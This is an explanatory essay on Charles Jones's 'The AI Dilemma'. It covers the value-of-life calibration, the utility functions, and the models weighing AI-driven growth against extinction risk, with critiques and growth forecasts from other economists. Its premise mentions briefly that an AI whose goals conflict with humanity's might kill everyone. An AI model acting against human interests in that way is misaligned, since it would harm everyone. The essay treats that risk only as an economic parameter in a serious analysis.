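# Charles Jones's "The AI Dilemma": weighing economic growth against the risk of extinction

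## The question Jones asks and how he puts a value on life

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for very fast economic growth. Jones thinks artificial intelligence (AI) might raise living standards more than electricity or the internet did, because programs that can do research would remove the limit that the supply of human researchers places on new ideas. He thinks it might also kill everyone, if people build something more capable than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs. He asks under what conditions work on AI should continue or stop.

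Jones thinks AI's potential to raise growth and its potential to cause extinction are correlated. An AI too weak to speed up research would probably be too weak to threaten anyone's survival, and an AI powerful enough to make everyone rich is the kind most likely to be dangerous. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 interview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he put this tentatively: "Maybe those two things go together." If he is right, we can't avoid the choice by hoping for growth without the danger.

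Jones uses deliberately simple models to find out which assumptions most affect how much extinction risk is acceptable. He doesn't offer a verdict on whether to shut AI down. His answers vary enormously, and under one standard assumption about wellbeing, even a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking.

### The paper and its author

Jones, a professor at Stanford's business school, has spent his career on the theory of long-run growth. He presented the dilemma on 26 May 2023 at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American academic economists, published his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), that November. Jones published the final version in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024.

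Jones has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He took the job eighteen months after "The AI Dilemma" came out. He disclosed it in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and added that Anthropic first approached him when that article was already in proofs. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) counted him among several prominent academics who have made similar moves, and reported worries that corporate backing can distort what researchers study and recommend.

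### What a year of life is worth

To weigh income against survival, Jones needs to measure both in the same unit. Economists do this by looking at the small risks that people already take for money. Some jobs pay more because they are deadlier, and the difference in pay shows how much workers want in return for the extra danger. Suppose each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It applies to small changes in risk, not to certain death.

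Jones starts from a figure of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Dividing one by the other gives $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what an average person consumes in it. (The exact ratio is 6.25, which he rounds to 6.)

Other assumptions would raise this ratio. According to Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL*, the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million for 2024. With Jones's other two figures unchanged, that would raise the ratio from 6 to about 8.6. Jones's division also gives a year of life four decades away the same value as this year. If people discount later years at 3% a year, the original $10 million works out at about $430,000 per year of life, or nearly 11 times consumption. Both changes raise the value of life relative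 to consumption and would make the models more cautious, so a ratio of 6, if anything, favors taking the risk.

### From consumption to wellbeing

The ratio of 6 belongs to an average American today. The prize in Jones's gamble is a far richer world, and he needs to know what a year of life would be worth there too. For that he uses a utility function, a formula that converts a person's yearly consumption, c, into wellbeing, u(c). His is the usual one in macroeconomics with a constant, ū, added:

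u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ equals 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and u(c) = ū + log c.

The parameter γ measures risk aversion and sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. One more dollar adds wellbeing in proportion to c^(−γ), where c is the person's consumption. If their consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

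Utility has no natural zero, so Jones can set the utility of death to zero. Life must then have positive utility for anyone to prefer it to death, which is why the formula includes the constant ū. With γ = 2, the consumption term is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so without ū even a comfortable life would have lower utility than death.

That negative term also makes ū a ceiling when γ is 2. As consumption grows, −1/c approaches zero and wellbeing rises towards ū, which even infinite consumption would not exceed. Economists call this bounded utility, and it holds for every γ above 1. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so infinite consumption would bring infinite wellbeing.

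### Deriving and calibrating v(c)

Jones can now write the value of a year of life as a formula. A year alive at consumption c yields u(c) units of wellbeing. Dividing by u′(c), the wellbeing that one more dollar brings, turns those units into dollars. Dividing again by c expresses the result in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

If every dollar were worth the same, and wellbeing were simply proportional to consumption, v would equal 1: a year of life would be worth exactly what the person spent in it. It comes out higher because the first dollars of the year, which buy food and shelter, matter much more than the last ones, and u′(c) prices everything at the value of the last. For Jones's utility function u′(c)·c is c^(1−γ), so

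v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

and in the log case v(c) = ū + log c.

Calibration means choosing ū so that the formula reproduces the observed ratio. Jones sets today's average consumption to 1 and requires v(1) = 6. With log utility this gives ū = 6. With γ = 2 the second term is −1, so ū must be 7, and with γ = 3 it is −½, so ū must be 6.5. By construction the three versions agree about an average American today. They disagree about everybody else:

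| Yearly consumption | v, log utility (γ = 1) | v, γ = 2 | v, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 (today's average) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

With log utility, a tenfold rise in consumption makes a year of life worth about eight times consumption instead of six. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and with γ = 3 it rises with the square of consumption. The calibration also determines how much more wellbeing extra income can provide. An average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that income could provide if γ is 2, and twelve-thirteenths if γ is 3.

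### Rich people, poor people and risk

A lasting 1% rise in consumption is worth accepting a one-off risk of death of up to roughly 1/v percent. For the average American, with v at 6, that is 1 in 600. If γ = 2, someone living on $20,000 should accept a risk of up to 1 in 250 for the same percentage gain, and someone living on $80,000 no more than about 1 in 1,300. The poorer person gains more wellbeing from the extra consumption and would lose less by dying. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and low-income people in the United States, should be more willing than the rich to accept risk from AI. With log utility the difference is much smaller (about 1 in 530 against 1 in 670).

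People can also differ in γ. In the SIEPR interview, Jones pointed out that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so may take gambles that most people would refuse.

Applying the formula to very low incomes would be a mistake. At γ = 2, the calibrated function turns negative below one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that living on less than that is worse than death.

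At γ = 3 the line is at about $11,000. Jones acknowledged this kind of threshold in earlier work but set it aside because it is very low for plausible values. Yet he also puts living standards in the least developed countries at about one-fiftieth of American ones, which is well under either line. The claim that poorer people should accept more risk is sound for moderate differences in income, but the bounded versions cannot describe the world's poorest people.

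### Where the method comes from

The same reasoning applies to one society as it grows richer. In "The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending" (2007), Robert Hall and Jones used it to explain why rich countries spend so much on medicine. The more people consume in a given year, the less additional consumption adds to their wellbeing, while an extra year of life adds a whole year of wellbeing. As their incomes rise, people should therefore spend a growing share on staying alive.

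Jones then turned from health to dangerous inventions. In *Life and Growth* (2013), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2016, he describes a "Russian roulette" model of growth. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by some percentage, ḡ, but with a small probability, π, it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Going ahead is worthwhile as long as

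ḡ > (π/(1−π))·v(c)

The available growth and the risk stay constant across generations, while v(c) rises with income if γ is 1 or more. The right-hand side therefore eventually exceeds the left, and a society that is rich enough should stop.

How soon society should stop research depends heavily on γ. Suppose research brings 2% growth at a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster. Society should then stop once v reaches about 20. With the calibration above, this happens when consumption is three times today's level if γ is 2, and roughly a million times today's level under log utility (γ = 1).

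In a fuller version of the model, Jones lets scientists work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that reduce mortality. As people get richer, the best policy moves scientists and workers towards saving lives. In his example, consumption growth might slow from 4% to 1% a year rather than stop. *The AI Dilemma* keeps the utility function and v(c) from this work, but considers larger possible gains and losses.

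### How well anyone knows γ

One way to estimate γ is to look at how the value of a statistical life changes as incomes rise. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v percent. At today's v of 6, the increase is about 1.2% under log utility (γ = 1) and 2.2% if γ is 2.

The estimates conflict. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied young American men between 1940 and 1980, and their figures imply that the value of a statistical life rose by more than 1% for each 1% rise in consumption. Trammell reads this as consistent with γ above 1. W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy argued in 2003 that more recent data suggest a rise of only 0.5% or 0.6%. With their numbers, Jones's formula gives a γ of about 0.3 to 0.4, which would mean that wellbeing has no ceiling and v falls as people get richer.

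Even a precise estimate would be a poor guide to how people many times richer than today's would value more income. American incomes rose only a few-fold in the period Costa and Kahn studied, whereas the largest gain in Jones's first model is 55-fold. Trammell raises the deeper problem that the goods on sale change. He argues that unlimited quantities of everything available in London in 1500 would leave a typical person worse off than a sufficient quantity of what London sells now. Evidence from people's choices at one date shows how quickly they tire of more of the existing goods, but not how much they would value goods that nobody has invented yet. An AI that made the economy grow at record speed would presumably invent many such goods.

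Trammell tries to measure wellbeing without assuming a fixed utility function, by combining interest rates with changes in the value of a statistical life. He estimates that the wellbeing a young American man could expect from life more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, far more than rising consumption alone would suggest, even under log utility. He cautions that the early estimates of the value of life may be off, or that workers may have misjudged how dangerous their jobs were. But if new products keep extra spending worthwhile, the ceiling ū rises over time, and growth is worth more than the bounded versions of Jones's model allow. Jones runs his calculations with several values of γ and does not try to determine which is right.

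## Calculating how much extinction risk the gains would justify

Jones calculates the acceptable risk with two models. In the simpler one, society can switch its AI off and has to choose how long to run it.

### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ, the annual risk, that the AI kills everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at the moment of that choice. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c₀·e^(gT) every year from then on, where c₀ is today's consumption. Expected welfare is therefore

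e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c)

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing.

Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g, which adds g·u′(c)·c to each person's yearly wellbeing. It also brings a probability δ of losing that wellbeing, u(c), altogether. Society should keep going while the gain, g·u′(c)·c, exceeds the expected loss, δ·u(c), and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ·u′(c)·c gives the stopping rule:

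v(c*) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, when consumption is at c*, the level at which society should stop. The number of people (N) and the rate at which they discount the future (ρ) have dropped out, because in this model growth and extinction would both affect everybody forever.

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, which he says gives AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, and calls both values "completely made up".

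At 10% growth and 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, up from 6 times today. With log utility, this ratio, v, is 6 + log c (counting today's consumption as 1), so log c has to rise by 4. Consumption then grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The average American's consumption would rise from $40,000 a year to about $2.2 million. But at 1% a year, the risk of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

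With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| Utility | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log (γ = 1) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI under any of the three utility functions. It should start only if the annual risk is below about 1.7%. Jones thinks the uncertainty about annual risk easily covers both 1% and 2%, so we can't tell from this model whether a society with log utility should run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

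The log-utility gamble is also less attractive than the 55-fold gain suggests. Expected wellbeing rises only from 6 to 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would capture almost four-fifths of that improvement, with an 18% risk of extinction instead of 33%. A lower annual risk would also make the total risk higher, because the rule would have society run the AI for longer. If the annual risk were 0.5%, society would run it for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction over that time.

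### The one-in-three figure in 2026

On 25 June 2026, days before Jones started at Anthropic, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, posted the paper's sentence about the log-utility case, in which it is optimal to accept "a 1 in 3 chance of ending human existence" in exchange for a two-in-three chance of the 55-fold gain. A week later, Kovalenko (2026) wrote in the Ukrainian outlet Focus that Jones himself considers the risk acceptable, in an article titled *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33% probability of human extinction").

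Miotti's quotation is accurate and includes the words "with log utility". But few readers would know how much those words restrict the claim, or that the 1% annual risk behind it is invented. Kovalenko's reading is wrong. In the same paper, Jones calls what log utility implies about infinite consumption "unappealing" and points to a large economic literature that uses values of γ above 1. Still, he has helped make the number famous. In slides from November, Jones (2025) lists "Log utility: Willing to take a 33% risk!" as his first finding, before adding that the cutoff "plummets" when γ is 2 or 3.

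### Growth that would happen without AI

The first model assumes that consumption never grows again once society switches the AI off, a flaw that greatly affects the one-in-three result. At the ordinary American growth rate of 2% a year, consumption would rise 55-fold in 200 years without AI.

In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden (2024) added this growth back. He assumed that consumption grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and he spread the extinction risk over the years it runs. With γ = 1.01, which is very close to log utility, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, cutting the total extinction risk from 31% to about 14%. The running time falls because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and because extinction would destroy a future that was going to be richer anyway.

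On these assumptions the discount rate matters too, since it determines how much that richer future is worth. With log utility, society should stop when

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI. At a discount rate of 5% the AI should run for 16 years, at 2% for 10 years, and at 1% there is no gain in starting it. With γ = 2 or 3, society should not start it at any discount rate below 7%. Houlden found that ordinary growth makes little difference if AI brings growth much faster than 10%. But for the case that made the paper notorious, his correction removes at least half of the acceptable risk.

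### A single gamble at adoption

Jones's second model assumes from the start that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. If it adopts AI, every human dies at that moment with probability δ. Because δ is a one-time risk, it isn't comparable with the 1% annual risk above.

If U is the total welfare of everyone who will ever live, discounted over time, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ)·U(with AI) exceeds U(without AI). The largest acceptable risk, or risk cutoff, is

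δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

For γ above 1, and with today's population and consumption both set to 1, welfare is

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)·(r + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling ū from today. The second is the welfare lost because they don't, and it shrinks as the growth rate, g, rises. The effective discount rate, r, equals ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is each person's yearly probability of dying. Births lower r because they add people to enjoy the future, and deaths raise it. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so r is 2% and life expectancy is 100 years.

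The November 2023 working paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The singularity is the extreme case in which AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. With γ = 2, wellbeing today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so infinite consumption would add at most one-seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, once we discount the future at 2%. AI therefore adds 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%, of welfare at the ceiling. The full formula gives the same result, since welfare is 325 without AI and 350 with it, and 1 − 325/350 is 7.1%.

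When γ = 2, growth of 10% a year brings people near the upper limit on utility fairly quickly, so infinite growth raises the extinction-risk cutoff by only about two percentage points.

With γ = 1.01, wellbeing still has a ceiling, but it is 106, almost 18 times today's level, so infinite consumption is worth nearly any risk of extinction. With log utility (γ = 1), there is no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction. This result follows from assuming that wellbeing can grow without limit and that consumption becomes infinite, so it's hard to see it as a discovery about AI.

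### If AI also lengthens lives

An AI that makes research much faster would presumably also produce medical advances. Jones supposes that it halves the yearly probability of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff for γ = 2 then rises from 4.9% to 29%, and the cutoff for γ = 3 rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

As in Hall and Jones's account of health spending, added years of life are not subject to the diminishing returns that reduce the value of extra consumption. If γ is very large, extra consumption is worth almost nothing, and only the added years count. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so welfare is proportional to 1/0.02 without AI and to 1/0.015 with it. The cutoff therefore tends to 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%. Most of the 29% and 26.5% cutoffs comes from medicine and very little from economic growth.

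Jones says mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". If people face an ordinary yearly death rate m and an annual extinction risk δ, each person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that added half a percentage point of annual extinction risk and removed half a point of ordinary mortality would leave everyone's life expectancy unchanged. Houlden shows that population growth offsets risk in the same way in the first model. If running the AI makes the population grow at a rate n, the stopping rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), and once n is as large as δ there is never a reason to stop.

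Jones acknowledges that the medical gain he assumes is enormous. It is larger than "halving mortality" suggests, because the model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age. In real populations the risk roughly doubles with every eight years of adult life, so halving it at all ages would add about eight years to life expectancy, not the hundred in the model. AI would have to slow or stop aging to produce the 200-year lives behind these cutoffs.

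### Giving the future more weight

In the second model, whether people who care more about future generations should accept less extinction risk depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recalculates the singularity case. Without medical gains, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would destroy the long future that follows. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective discount rate approaches zero.

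When mortality also halves, the cutoff rises instead to 91% for both values of γ. In this case, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The value of a steady stream of wellbeing is inversely proportional to this rate, so the same stream is worth eleven times as much with AI.

That multiplication comes more from population growth than from longer lives. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After 500 years there would be 12 times as many people as without AI. If AI also led people to have fewer children, much of this gain would disappear.

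Jones anticipated the objection and replied with an example in which the number of births each year is constant, each person lives for a fixed number of years, and society doesn't discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total welfare, which justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to 50%. The cutoff can therefore be large without endless population growth, though 50% is well below 91%. If medical advances add only eight years to an 80-year life, the cutoff falls to 9%.

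Jones later changed this part of the model. In the version that Houlden summarized in April 2024, individuals apply one discount rate to their own lives and society applies another to later generations. When γ is very large, doubling a 100-year life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 25% if individuals discount their own futures at 1% a year. Greater concern for later generations doesn't raise that figure, because it increases welfare with and without AI in the same proportion. The 91% result therefore depends on how the 2023 draft treats births and discounting, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a general consequence of caring about the long term.

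### Counting people

Both models add up everyone's wellbeing, so a larger population is better as long as its members have lives worth living. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* explores what happens if AI can also change the birth rate, which seems likely for a technology that can double lifespans. The acceptable risk then rises linearly with population growth. It reaches 100% when the population growth rate equals the rate at which society discounts the future. Beyond that point, total welfare is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

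The post compares several ways of valuing the extra people, assuming a singularity and an increase in population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If every additional person counts equally, the cutoff is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's own version. If additional people count for less as the population grows, the cutoff is 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value declines. The 8% is close to what infinite consumption alone justifies when γ is 2, so in that case the extra people add almost nothing. The philosophical choice of how to value extra people therefore changes the cutoff by more than the choice between 10% growth and a singularity does when γ is 2 or 3.

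As Houlden mentions, maximizing expected total welfare also notoriously implies that one should take an even bet between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, and take it again each time it is offered. Humanity would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten such bets. Kovalenko quoted social media users who made a related complaint, that a poker player can trust the odds because there are more hands to play after a bad one. Jones's models consider a single decision about AI. If society faces a new decision with each generation of more powerful systems, applying a cutoff that looks tolerable for one decision to all of them could be ruinous.

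### Extinction compared with the same number of deaths

Jones concedes that his method treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

Even someone who cares only about total welfare has a good reason to reject the equivalence between a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of humanity. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could have children, and the population might eventually return to its former size. Extinction would permanently prevent everyone who might have lived later. The two losses are equal in Jones's models only because the population there never recovers from losing a tenth of its people. Besides the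 wellbeing of those alive at any one time, people may also value things that would end with humanity, such as its languages, its science and the projects that earlier generations left unfinished.

Jones sets the value of extinction at zero, the same as an individual's death, so his cutoffs don't include any additional loss from extinction itself. If extinction were also bad in itself, by an amount equal to all the welfare in a future with AI, every cutoff in the second model would halve. When γ is 2, an AI that brought 10% growth and 200-year lives would then justify a risk of 14.5% instead of 29%.

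## Choosing the growth figure: what task-based models say

The 10% growth in Jones's models is a generous assumption, not an estimate. Several economists have estimated AI's effect by asking which tasks machines will take over and how much that will add to growth. Most of their estimates for the next few decades are far below 10%, and slower growth justifies taking less risk of extinction.

### How automation could produce 10% growth

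Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter from 2019, treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. (Charles is the second Jones, and the first is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University.) They start from a model by Joseph Zeira in which producing anything takes many tasks, and machines do some of them while people do the rest:

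Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (the machines), L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines perform. In the long run, income per person grows at g_A/(1−α), where g_A is the growth rate of A. We divide by 1−α because a richer economy builds more machines, which make it richer still. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, income per person grows by 2% a year when machines do 40% of the work and by 10% when they do 88%.

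This formula fits history badly. It predicts that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over tasks after the Industrial Revolution, but they were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When a sector such as farming becomes very productive, its products get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks. Spending shifts to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce, and those activities come to limit how fast the whole economy grows.

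Growth could explode if machines also come up with new ideas. Higher output would then fund more research, which would raise output again, and a shortage of human scientists would no longer slow the loop. If every task in both production and research is automated, income can become infinite within a finite time. If a few essential steps in research still need people, Baumol's mechanism can prevent the explosion. Theory therefore allows almost any growth rate and gives no particular reason to choose 10%.

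### Two estimates for the next decade

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP growth is the part of output growth that doesn't come from more labor or capital. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, a 15% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises TFP by 0.75% over a decade, or about 0.07 points a year.

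Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of Acemoglu's inputs were too low, and put the gain at 0.7 points a year. A gain that large requires something like a 25% saving on 28% of the economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions both estimates. They differ tenfold because they rest on different judgments about how much work AI can do and how cheaply. Both sides made those judgments in 2024, about much weaker systems than today's. The multiplication also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out the faster research that Jones thinks could make AI different from earlier technologies.

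### Weak links

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti build a model that does include research. They assume that tasks are weak links, meaning that a large supply of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. In its simplest form, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They set σ at 0.3. For any σ below 1, the exponent on Yᵢ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum, and the remaining tasks determine the total. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 2 units, output is 1. Make the first task infinitely productive, and output only doubles.

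More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.3, infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. These results are very sensitive to σ. With σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%, and with σ = 0.75 it would more than triple GDP.

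The history of computing suggests that weak links are real. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which one to invert. In slides from May 2026, he adds that information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of the American economy since the 1980s because its prices fell as fast as its use spread.

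### What would have happened without further automation

To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement".

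With those estimates they ran a counterfactual for the American private business sector in which machines keep improving at their historical rate but take over no new tasks after 1950. This eliminates 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines get far better at the jobs they already did in 1950, while people go on doing everything else almost as slowly as before. Most of the growth came from moving more and more work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

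The 87% figure depends on the value chosen for σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The results are even more sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The qualitative conclusion that growth depends on automating more tasks as well as on better machines follows largely from the assumption of weak links.

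### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output helps produce more ideas. They run the model twice, with different assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth accelerates from 2% a year but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever makes almost no difference over the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, if people keep their 3%.

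The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, a rate the actual economy has not sustained, so it is safer to read 2060 as "about 40 years after machines start improving this fast."

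A single number, Φ, summarizes the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ))/g

Here h is the yearly improvement in human productivity (0.5%), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output (3%). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at nΦ/(1−Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth. In the historical simulation, x is 1.7% and Φ is about 0.95, so income growth would eventually settle at 19% a year if population grew at 1%. In the computer simulation, x is 4% and Φ is about 2, so growth would explode.

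The historical case is therefore very close to the threshold. Under the approximate formula, raising x from 1.7% to 1.8% crosses it. But crossing it would make little difference this century, because an economy with Φ near 1 accelerates extremely slowly. Jones told Stanford's business school in a podcast introduced by McDowell (2026) that growth in many of the simulations eventually reaches 30% a year or more, but so gradually that the acceleration is barely noticeable for 75 years.

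All these figures are preliminary and have changed considerably. In the historical case, Jones's February slides had growth passing 4% before the end of the century. The comparable figure was 2.9% in March and 3% in May. In the computer case, the figure for growth in 2040 rose from almost 10% in the March draft to 13% in May. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reported that automation accounted for around half of past growth. Every revision has kept the slow start in the historical case, which is a better guide than any single percentage.

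### Why others expect faster growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticized many arguments against explosive growth for naming a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it would still allow. Jones and Tonetti later did that calculation, and their critics now mostly dispute how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responded to an earlier draft. Coey points out that the model has one general stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would earn the most. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so self-improving AI can't advance faster than the rest of the economy. And it treats AI as better machinery, when a program that does a software engineer's job is closer to an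 extra worker whom a company can copy. Coey concedes that these changes are much easier to propose than to model.

Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who currently leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, each research sector has its own ideas, and progress in one sector speeds up the others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. In an interview for *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek put the time at "as little as three years".

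Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn that result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. They expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Someone who expects robots to match people at such work by about 2030 could accept Jones and Tonetti's whole model and still predict an explosion soon, since σ stops limiting growth once no essential task needs a person. Historical data can't settle the matter, because the series behind the simulations end in 2023 at the latest, too early to show whether general-purpose AI has broken the old pattern.

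So far, growth in the wider economy hasn't broken from its trend. Korinek himself told Cole in 2026 that AI isn't visible yet in the broad economic statistics.

### The case for 4–5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas take a position between the two. They accept that AI's capabilities are growing extremely fast, and they say standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that the uncertainty is enormous.

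They recommend thinking about levels of income first. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. Americans would be more than four times as rich after 15 years at Jones's 10%, and about 50 times as rich at the 30% that Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested for the coming decade.

Moll and Imas argue that growth can reach double digits that soon only if five things all happen. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and AI has to automate research well enough to cause explosive technological growth. People must keep spending heavily on the automated goods instead of shifting to things machines can't supply, such as land or personal attention. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. They note that Anthropic's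 own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

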